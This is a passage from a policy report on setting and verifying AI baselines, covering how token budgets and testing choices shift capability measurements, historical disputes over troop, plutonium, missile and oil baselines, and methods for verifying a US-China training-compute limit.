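Unlike the ECI formula, this one has no slope, so it assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI then rescales the results so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so DeepSeek would have about a 24% chance of correctly answering a question that Opus would get right half the time.

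CAISI gave five fields equal weight when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used only one test for abstract reasoning, the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek scored 46% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 two months later lists no test of abstract reasoning. The lag was eight months in the first report and six in the second, and it may have fallen partly because CAISI dropped a field in which Chinese models were weak.

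The institutes' figures are closer to each other than to the developers' own. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with models only two months older. CAISI agreed that it was about as good as Opus 4.6 on public mathematics tests, but it scored 44% against 60% for Opus on PortBench, a private test that requires models to rewrite programs in another language. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post warns that private tests may overstate it, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version of an open model. CAISI avoided this by running the Chinese models on its own servers and reproducing some of the developers' scores first.

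AISI and CAISI made only one comparison in common, of GLM-5.2's cyber skills on fairly short tasks, and both named the same closed model. Their agreement is encouraging because AISI used its own private tasks and CAISI used mostly public ones. But CAISI ran its tests with Inspect, software that AISI develops, so an error in the software could affect both results.

Later results suggest that four months is too low for cyber skills. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 led the open models on a new cyber index but was six to seven months behind the closed ones. Epoch also thinks its four-month figure may be too low, partly because the leading companies do not always release their best models. A regulator using the lag would have to specify the tasks, what counts as catching up, and the date on which a closed model counts. Otherwise, its estimate could be anywhere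 from about three to eight months.

### How a token budget changes the result

Testers also have to decide how long a model may work on a task. They usually set a token budget and count an attempt as a failure if it is unfinished when the budget runs out. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied the effect of this budget for AISI. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task under each of two conditions. In one condition, the software told the model after every submission whether its answer was correct, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The software also condensed long conversations.

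| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

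The gains on the first two benchmarks varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only 12 of its problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 points without it. Real users can seldom give such perfect feedback, so the larger gain reflects potential more than everyday performance.

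AISI's own summary of this work, *More compute, more capability*, makes the gains on the software tests look larger. It reports that performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The table shows gains of about one point or less because it starts from the largest budgets that other testers had used. AISI reports both figures honestly, but a reader who saw only one would misjudge the other.

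The effect is larger in cyber tests. AISI found that the best models' 80% time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. The number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a task takes a person, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Older models gain less from a larger budget because they would fail those tasks anyway.

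The token budget therefore affects the measured growth rate as well as the measured level. For models from the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. It had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget, for a period starting in late 2024, which is growth of about 5.9-fold a year. If the trend were 60% steeper over that whole period, growth would be about 17-fold a year. A rule that halved the number of doublings a year would then allow a developer annual growth of 2.4-fold under the first baseline and 4.1-fold under the second.

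The comparison between open-weight and closed models seems to be less sensitive to the token budget. When AISI repeated its short cyber tests with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models. A budget that is too small lowers the scores of both models, so much of the error cancels out when their abilities are similar.

Two testers can even count tokens differently. McFadyen and colleagues counted every token a model read or wrote. CAISI uses a weighted count in which a token the model writes counts fully, new input counts 23%, and all input, including text the model rereads, counts a further 2%. If a model writes 100,000 tokens and reads 2 million, of which 300,000 are new, the first method gives 2.1 million tokens and CAISI's gives 209,000 (100,000 + 69,000 + 40,000). This run would use 84% of an unweighted budget of 2.5 million tokens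 but only 21% of a weighted budget of 1 million, although the weighted budget looks stricter.

Testers' results can also differ because they have different access to the models. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of recent American models with the outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. A tester with only the public versions would see more refusals, which would lower the American models' scores and make the Chinese models look closer in capability.

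### What joint tests have shown

One remedy is for institutes to run tests together. The United States and nine other governments share evaluation methods through an international network, which began work in November 2024. In its first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method, or in how each institute hosted the model, could change the results. In a 2025 exercise, members tested agents, which take many steps on their own, mainly to study the testing method rather than to rank models.

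AISI has also compared findings with Irregular, a private AI security company. On a subset of private cyber tasks, AISI limited models by tokens, while Irregular limited them by turns, meaning rounds of action and response. Both found that newer models made better use of a larger budget, which reproduces the general finding but doesn't provide a common number.

The most useful joint test for judging precision came in July 2026, when AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the results a week after the model's release. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

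The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench. CAISI's own report, dated two weeks earlier, gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. If the joint score has a similar error, the difference is about two standard errors, so chance could explain it but may well not. Neither report explains the difference. It doesn't affect the ranking, since Kimi K3 is well ahead of both figures. It would matter under a limit on growth, because the joint score is 12% higher than CAISI's for the same model on nominally the same test.

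Institutes seem able to reproduce rankings more reliably than exact scores. If a rule depended on exact scores, institutes would need to publish all the details needed to rerun a test, including the hosting arrangements. The joint report on Kimi K3 omits some of these details and was marked preliminary because it was published in a week.

### Chinese testers and international reports

China has no single counterpart to AISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which introduced itself internationally in 2025, is a network of existing universities and laboratories. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published tests of Chinese and American models in July 2025, covering risks such as cyberattack, biological weapons, persuasion and self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones and found no model in the red. Such zones can trigger safety measures, but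 they are too coarse to show how fast capabilities are growing.

Chinese testers also have less access to American models than American testers have to Chinese ones. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro without asking permission. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and a Chinese institute is very unlikely to get an American model early or with its safeguards off. China could therefore check CAISI's figures for a Chinese open model, but not for the American model CAISI compared it with. The American advantage would shrink if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models openly, and some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are already available only through the developer's servers.

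Two international efforts that might seem better placed to satisfy both countries assess only existing research. Neither tests models or collects declarations of compute, so a figure they cite is not a second measurement. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has an advisory panel with members nominated by about 30 countries, including China. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity.

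They could still help with definitions. Most of the spread in the open-weight estimates came from choices that a committee could settle without testing any models, such as which tasks to include and when an open model counts as having caught up. A definition agreed by a panel with Chinese and American members would probably carry more weight than one from CAISI, but someone would still have to run the tests.

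### The case for a public institute

The best reason to give a government institute that job is its authority. A developer may ignore a nonprofit's request, but it has reason to cooperate with a body whose government buys its products and can pass laws. A parliament can also make voluntary access mandatory and question the institute's director, as British MPs did about Mythos 5.1. Staff with security clearance can handle material that a company would not give to an outside group, including models with their safeguards off.

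Public funding is only a limited reason to prefer government institutes. AISI's budget is large for this field, but METR's donors recently committed nearly as much. No developer or single donor can withdraw a tax-funded institute's income, but ministers can, and the unpublished results on DeepSeek-R1 suggest that ministers can also harm the institute without cutting its budget.

The main objection is that a rival state may not accept the figures. Part of CAISI's job is to secure American leadership in AI, and it has reported that Chinese models are behind. Its figures may still be right. It chose its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek's results, published its formula and praised the Chinese models where they did well. But outsiders cannot freely inspect the questions in PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, two of the tests on which DeepSeek fell furthest behind. A Chinese official who suspected bias would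 therefore have to trust CAISI on some of the most important evidence.

AISI has a better claim to be neutral, because Britain has no developer competing for first place and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered the country as an "honest broker". Beijing could reply that AISI can test American models only as long as Washington permits it. The two institutes' agreement on GLM-5.2 would also do little to persuade a sceptic in Beijing, since they are allies and use the same software. It would be far more convincing if a Chinese institute ran its own tests and also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, but the institute would need access to Opus 4.6.

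## Disputed baselines in arms control, nuclear safeguards and oil quotas

Rival states have had to agree on starting figures before, for troops, plutonium, missiles and oil. Governments disagreed for years about how many soldiers or barrels there were, even though these are much easier to measure than a model's abilities.

### Counting soldiers in Vienna

From October 1973 to February 1989, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna over cutting their forces in Central Europe. Delegates from 12 NATO countries and seven Warsaw Pact countries met every week (Brady, 1981, *Negotiating European Security*). By 1978 both sides accepted in principle a limit of 900,000 troops each, of whom up to 700,000 could be ground forces, but they never agreed on how many troops the Warsaw Pact started with.

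In 1976 the Warsaw Pact presented a count of its troops that was much lower than the Western count. The Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* explains that, on Western data, the Pact would have had to withdraw some 240,000 troops and NATO 90,000 to 100,000. A cut of 240,000 implies a Pact total of about 1.14 million.

| Warsaw Pact forces in Central Europe | Pact's count | NATO's count |
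|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 805,000 | About 960,000 |
| All troops | 987,300 | About 1,140,000 |
| Cut needed to reach 900,000 | 87,300 | About 240,000 |

By the Pact's figures, the two alliances were roughly equal and would make similar cuts. If NATO's figures were right and the Pact withdrew only 87,300 troops, the Pact would still have more than a million in the region. The baseline therefore mattered even with an equal ceiling, because each side planned to judge the other's final level partly by subtracting withdrawals from the starting figure.

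Each alliance produced its own figures, and NATO's members bargained over theirs. The CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks*, a cover note to three background papers, calls military manpower the talks' principal "currency" and mentions the bureaucratic machinery for reaching estimates that all of NATO could accept. According to a file the CIA later released, American delegates to one NATO data conference had instructions to enter a formal reservation if the allies voted for totals materially higher than those agreed in June.

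The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute outside both alliances, put NATO's ground forces at 800,000 and the Pact's at about 925,000 in mid-1975. The Press' *Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned* (1976) reported that the Dutch chief delegate thought the first number too high and the second too low, which would make the Pact's lead larger. In 1988 the institute credited NATO with slightly more troops than the Pact across Europe, 2.34 million to 2.14 million, while a NATO report gave the Pact a huge advantage. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* reported NATO's suggestion that differences in counting rules and definitions could explain such gaps. Neither alliance had promised to accept the institute's figures, so they did not settle the dispute.

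The disagreement was political as well as technical. Bluth, a historian who used newly opened Eastern archives, found that the Pact wanted to keep its advantages while limiting West Germany's forces. A higher official count would have made that harder.

The talks ended without a treaty. In January 1989 the Pact published detailed data on its forces for the first time, again claiming "rough parity" (Los Angeles Times, *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*). An American official nonetheless called the numbers "in the right ballpark" (Los Angeles Times, *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*). New negotiations opened that March and produced a treaty in 1990. It limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons instead of soldiers, and it gave each side the right to inspect. Tanks are easier to define and harder to hide than soldiers, but the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's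 willingness to make much larger cuts than NATO probably mattered more than the switch to limiting weapons.

### North Korea's plutonium declaration

Nuclear safeguards add an outside body that checks and holds the figures. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency then checks whether the declared amounts are accurate (correctness) and whether the state left anything out (completeness). Inspectors can test correctness by measuring what the state shows them, but to test completeness they need evidence of what it has not shown them.

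North Korea submitted its declaration in May 1992. It said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, in a single campaign in 1990. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, describes how inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes where technicians had handled the plutonium, and then dated the residue. Freshly purified plutonium contains almost no americium-241. This builds up as one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays with a half-life of about 14 years. After *t* years:

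americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(*t*/14) − 1

The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. The samples indicated separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The plutonium in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the finished plutonium, though both supposedly came from the same fuel. North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had got into the tank. Some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's explanations could account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the glove boxes.

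The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium there actually was. The extra plutonium could have been a few tens of grams at most if it came from a small research reactor, or several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor. Albright estimated that the total could be 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or two weapons, but warned that such estimates might be high because nobody wanted to underestimate the amount.

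To narrow the range, the agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites. Its inspectors had visited one in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building, but American satellite photographs showed that it had once had two storeys and that someone had since piled earth around the lower one. North Korea refused further access because the sites were military and because the agency was using information from a third party. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records the agency's reply that a site's military character could not exempt it from inspection. In April 1993, after North Korea had announced that it would leave the treaty, the agency's board found it in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council.

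In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the larger reactor quickly and would not let inspectors select fuel rods from known positions. Those rods could have shown whether the original fuel was still there, but within weeks the evidence was largely lost. The IAEA suspended about $250,000 a year in technical aid as its own penalty, while China and Japan opposed American efforts to get UN sanctions. Four years later, GAO's *IAEA's Activities in North Korea* still described verifying the 1992 declaration as future work.

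### Rebuilding South Africa's records

South Africa also made its first declaration in the early 1990s, but it wanted the IAEA to believe it. The difficulty was that one of its plants had produced highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs, for years before any inspector arrived. To find out how much, the agency's team calculated a balance for uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates:

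uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium

If the right-hand side is too small, some enriched uranium may be missing. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported an apparent discrepancy and a possible innocent cause. The plant had no formal programme for measuring depleted uranium, because its managers thought the material had little financial value.

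A small error in measuring depleted uranium can leave a large amount of uranium-235 unaccounted for. Suppose a plant turned 200 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 0.711% uranium-235, into about 700 kilograms of bomb material and 199.3 tonnes of depleted uranium. If the plant recorded 0.40% uranium-235 in the depleted uranium when the true value was 0.37%, about 60 kilograms of uranium-235 would be missing from its accounts, roughly enough for a Hiroshima-type bomb.

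The team therefore turned to other records, including electricity consumption since 1980 and logs of which parts of the plant had been running. The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many of its files went back to the mid-1970s. According to a recollection published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, those records made the completeness check possible.

In March 1993 South Africa revealed that it had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The IAEA's team had not been told this when it examined the inventory. It had even visited a site in the Kalahari where, as the agency later reported, South Africa had completed two shafts for nuclear tests. The agency then made four more visits and reviewed many thousands of records. *The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993) reported that the discrepancy at the bomb-material plant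 had shrunk substantially and that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of uranium the plant could have produced matched the declaration.

The agency chose those words carefully. Its head said categorical statements were impossible in this kind of work (IAEA, *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation*). Cochran, an outside physicist, was less satisfied. His *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (1993) estimated a stock of 731 kilograms, plus or minus 24, and a further inventory difference equivalent to two bombs' worth of material. The IAEA's conclusion deserves more weight because it had seen far more of the records, but readers had to trust its judgement about those records.

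### The START treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union limited long-range nuclear weapons in the 1991 START treaty without relying on an agency, as did the United States and Russia in New START, which was in force from 2011 to February 2026. Under both treaties, each side listed its own missiles, launchers and bombers with their locations and gave the other updated data every six months, so both sides held both sets of data.

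Under New START, the United States and Russia could check each other's data by satellite and by inspection. Each side could use satellites to count silos and submarines, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The treaty also allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten random picks would have a 65% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9^10).

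The parties had also agreed in advance what to count. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry 20 cruise missiles. The official totals therefore understated how many warheads the two air forces could deliver, but both governments could calculate them in the same way. In Vienna, by contrast, the alliances had argued over a figure that was meant to be accurate.

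Under the New START treaty, a joint US-Russian commission could discuss disagreements but not rule on them. From 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm that the United States had made some submarine launchers and bombers unusable for nuclear weapons, and the commission did not settle the complaint. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States then withheld its data. Each side still had its satellites and 12 years of the other's declarations, but the declarations could not show later changes. This kind of exchange does not need a neutral party to hold the data, but it lasts only as long as both sides want it to.

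### Three inspections or seven

The number of inspections in an arms control treaty depends on how much uncertainty the governments will accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a suspicious tremor might require an on-site inspection. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. An essay in War on the Rocks, a magazine on security policy, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate, rather than figures from technical experts. The Soviets also had to weigh the risk of spying.

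Suppose seismographs recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose among them at random. Three visits would have a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 14% chance. In practice, inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors, which would raise both chances. But no calculation could settle whether three visits were enough or seven were needed, because that depends on how much harm a secret test could do and what would happen to a state that was caught. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

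### Oil quotas and the incentive to start high

The oil exporters' organisation OPEC and its allies, together called OPEC+, use baselines to divide up production. A member's output target depends on its baseline, so a high baseline is worth money. In November 2025 the members agreed to base their 2027 targets on each country's maximum sustainable capacity. Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) defines this as the average daily output that a country could reach within 90 days and sustain for a year, including planned maintenance.

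The oil capacity of OPEC+ members cannot be measured directly from their output. Lawler, Ghaddar and Astakhova (2025) point out in *OPEC+ Members to Undergo Annual Oil Capacity Audit Under New Plan* that the members had not pumped without limits for more than five years. The group hired an American consultancy, DeGolyer and MacNaughton, to assess 19 of its 22 members. Russia, Iran and Venezuela, all under American sanctions, objected to an American firm, so another firm was to assess Russia and Venezuela, and Iran's baseline would come from its actual output from August to October 2026. The group thus got all its members to take part by accepting more than one method.

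The consultancy had also audited the reserves of Saudi Arabia's national oil company before its shares went on sale in 2019, so it already had some connection to its clients. Earlier attempts to set new baselines had failed too. Argus reported that disputes over the process, which included assessments by other consultancies, delayed the new baselines from 2025 to 2027.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026) reports that the consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.92 million barrels a day. Iraq insisted on 5.2 million. If every member had to produce 10% below its baseline, Iraq could sell another 252,000 barrels a day under the higher figure, worth about $7.4 billion a year at an assumed price of $80 a barrel. Iraq also asked for a quota of 5.9 million, more than the capacity it claimed, according to Khaleej Times' *Iraq in talks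 with Opec to raise oil quota* (2026).

Because of old disputes, OPEC measures members' output using estimates from analysts and the trade press, which it calls secondary sources, rather than members' own reports. For October 2026, Iraq reported almost 4.9 million barrels a day, well above its quota, while the secondary sources estimated 4.491 million (Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million*). A country with a quota normally gains by underreporting, but OPEC was reviewing capacity, so a high figure would help Iraq's case, though that may not be why Iraq reported it.

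At their meeting on 29 November, the ministers accepted the results as a reference for 2027 but let some members continue talks with the consultants until the end of March. They postponed the new targets until June. Russia's deputy prime minister said the capacities would also be approved in June, so it is unclear how much the ministers had settled. Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* notes that the group published neither the national results nor the names of the countries that wanted more talks.

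Iraq's strongest bargaining point was that it could leave OPEC. Angola left in 2024 over its quota, and the United Arab Emirates followed in 2026 after seeking a higher one for years. Gulf News' *Iraq considers suspending OPEC membership after Saudi Arabia rejects higher oil quota* cites a Reuters report that Iraq was considering suspending its membership. The oil ministry denied this, according to EconoTimes' *Iraq Rules Out OPEC Exit While Seeking 5.9 Million-Barrel-a-Day Quota* (2026). Generous baselines can also lead to quotas too high to limit output. An analyst quoted in Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026) expected OPEC+ to enter 2027 producing over two million barrels a day less than its quotas allowed.

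### What a holder of AI baselines can borrow

A holder of AI baselines would need the parties to agree beforehand on what happens during a dispute. Nobody had to accept the London institute's troop counts, and OPEC+ postponed its decision when a large producer objected. An agreement on AI could state that the measured figure applies until a challenger proves it wrong, much as the duties under the EU's AI Act continue while a provider contests its classification. A large developer or state could still withdraw, as Angola did from OPEC. Like the IAEA, which could establish a breach but do little about it, the holder would also need someone else to impose penalties.

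South Africa's uranium balance worked because uranium does not multiply. A developer can copy a trained model to another site and still have the original, so finding every declared copy does not show whether undeclared ones exist. A balance is more feasible for computation, because a set number of chips can perform only so many operations in a given time, but small errors would matter here too. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for OpenAI's Abilene site, 100,000 chips perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. If logs covered 95% of that, the missing 5% would be 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eight times the EU's threshold. Failed experiments are likely to have the worst records, for the same reason that depleted uranium did.

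A finished training run also leaves nothing like americium. Inspectors could not reliably date the run or count its operations exactly from the model alone, so they would depend on logs, which a developer can delete much faster than an operator can unload a reactor. Electricity bills are harder to alter because the supplier has a copy, but they give only an upper bound on the computation. Rules on keeping logs and old models should therefore come before any agreement on limits. South Africa's files survived without a rule requiring it, but a holder of AI baselines should not rely on that happening again.

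Chips also have many uses, unlike missile silos. The *War on the Rocks* essay draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare silos with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large computing cluster is as visible as a silo, but it can do many kinds of work. To learn whether the chips trained a forbidden model, an inspector may have to see commercial research or military work. Covers over warheads solved a simpler version of this problem, and designers of AI verification are looking for an equivalent.

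Capability is the hardest quantity to fit into any of these systems because it has no physical unit. Unlike a gram of plutonium, which is the same everywhere, a point on a capability index depends on the tests, the harness and the token budget. Oil capacity is the nearest parallel, since it also describes what someone could do under stated conditions. Negotiators could define capability similarly, with fixed tasks and a fixed budget, and count it by convention, as New START did with bombers. But AI models, unlike oil wells, can be trained on the test, and a definition that works for one generation of models may be useless for the next. Proposals for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA therefore suit compute much better than capability. A START-style exchange between the United States and China would also suit compute better, because satellites can be used to observe data centres but not to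 check test scores.

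## Checking a compute limit between the United States and China

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare all their training runs above 10^26 FLOP and let each other monitor them. Both could still train models of any size. California and New York use the same threshold, but most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 would fall below it, so a real agreement might need a lower one.

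A run of that size would occupy about 39,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, if each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 30% of that speed. To cheat, a government would have to hide that many chips or misreport how it used them.

Two papers describe how one country might check whether another is keeping to a compute limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based partly on 18 interviews with experts, sets out six layers of checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long individual methods would take to develop. Below, the host is the state whose chips are inspected, and the verifier is whoever inspects them.

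### What the baseline must contain

| Item | What each side declares | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number, type, owner and location | Sets a ceiling on total computation |
| Sites | Data centres at home and rented capacity abroad | Tells inspectors where to count |
| Power | Electricity supply and normal use at each site | Gives a second estimate of the number of chips |
| Current runs | Large runs in progress and the operations completed so far | Stops a party from passing off a new run as an old one |
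| Reference tests | Speed and power use of each chip type on known work | Gives later readings something to match |

Inspectors can also check the items against each other. Based on the figures used earlier for OpenAI's Abilene site, 300 MW can power about 103,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If the owner of a 300 MW site declared only 60,000, inspectors would want to know whether the remaining power was unused.

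Scher and Thiergart describe one way to make the reference tests. The host runs its most common permitted work while an inspector reads the code and records the chips' power use and network traffic. Afterwards the inspector watches only those readings, and asks to see the code again if they differ too much from the recorded pattern. The host would have to repeat the test whenever it changed its software substantially.

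### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues started from a framework that the IAEA uses and arrived at four claims that a verifier has to confirm:

- The host really did the work it declared.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- The host has no undeclared clusters of chips.

The first two claims concern correctness and the last two completeness. A cheater will target whichever claim is easiest to fake. If the verifier would detect a violation of any of the first three claims 90% of the time but would find a hidden cluster only 20% of the time, the agreement's overall detection rate is about 20%.

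Each layer, fully developed, could address all four claims, so that one layer could fail without defeating the whole system.

| Layer | What it measures | Who would operate it | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code, data and results | The host, with system software the verifier trusts | In part, but probably hackable |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Both sides vet the devices; the verifier analyses the samples | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
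| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Both sides vet the devices; the verifier analyses the readings | Basic sensors do, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | The verifier, with the host's cooperation | Yes, in other fields |
| Interviews | What staff reveal under questioning | The verifier's inspectors | Yes, in other fields |
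| National intelligence | What spies, hackers and intercepts find | Each state | Yes |

The first layer relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a model. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced related features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used some of them to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

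Such features have a poor security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust certificates from American-designed chips in American data centres, and the United States would have to trust those from Huawei's chips.

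Network taps and sensors avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them for security alone and attach them to existing chips. To keep the margin of error small, inspectors might need one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices. One per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise. Taps work only if the data are unencrypted or the host shares the key.

Sensors show how heavily the chips were used but not what they computed, so the verifier also needs to re-run parts of the declared training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals. The verifier picks one, repeats the next stretch of training with the same data, and checks whether the result roughly matches the next copy. It then adds up the confirmed work and compares the sum with the total estimated from the sensor readings.

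The comparison leaves room for cheating. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10^27 operations may take 1.5 × 10^27. A host could declare such a run, attribute the extra 5 × 10^26 operations to repetition, and use them for a secret run five times the threshold. A verifier could probably catch this if it checked how much repetition the declared code involves.

The last three layers rely on people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, any of whom might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet the verifier regularly in person. The method is cheap and could start soon. But a state could restrict a secret run to a small, closely watched team, which could shrink further as AI takes over more engineering. Employees would also need protection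 from prosecution at home for talking to a rival's inspectors.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build all six layers, but they expect hosts to be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend mainly on people and physical inspection.

### What could be ready first

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about an early agreement because they think inspectors with enough access often don't need new technology. Their estimates of development time start from November 2024.

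| Method | What it checks | Who would operate it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it is | Owners report to a central regulator | Under a year |
| Counting at data centres | Declared chips are present | Inspectors | Under a year |
| Bandwidth limits | Groups of chips cannot join a large run | The host installs them; inspectors check the equipment | Under a year |
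| Power and network patterns | Chips are still doing approved work | Inspectors, with temporary access to code | Under 2 years |
| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | Servers around the world | 2 to 4 years |
| Re-running parts of a run | The declared run took place | A data centre that both sides trust | 1 to 5 years |
| Sealed monitoring processor | What the neighbouring AI chip is doing | An authority that both sides accept | 2 to 5 years |

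Location signals depend on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 km away. That is enough to show that a chip has left the country, provided nobody has copied the secret key it uses to identify itself.

The sealed processor would sit in a tamper-proof box with the AI chip and destroy the chip if anyone forced the box open. Engineers could add it to chips already in use, which would be quicker than designing new AI chips. Each government would have to believe that the other had not built a back door into the processor.

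The bandwidth limit is the most promising of the early methods. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. A group can answer users' questions on its own, since only text has to go in and out, but in ordinary large-scale training the groups must constantly share updates to the model. For a model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full update is 800 gigabytes. Sending it over a link of 10 megabytes a second would take 22 hours, and a training run needs thousands of updates.

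The host can thus show that its chips are not doing prohibited training without revealing what they are used for. However, the limit would hamper permitted uses that involve images or video, and it would fail if researchers found ways to train with far less communication. With such methods, eight data centres with 5,000 chips each could together carry out a training run at the threshold, so exempting small sites would leave a large gap.

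### Chips that appear in nobody's records

All these methods except intelligence and whistleblowers start from chips the verifier knows about. Finding the remaining chips is the hardest part, and American export controls have made it harder by creating a smuggling trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000.

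The institute estimated the quantity of diverted chips in two ways. First, it added up alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, guessing that about a quarter of diversions come to light. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about a hidden trade.

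The low estimate would allow the following run in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

290,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP

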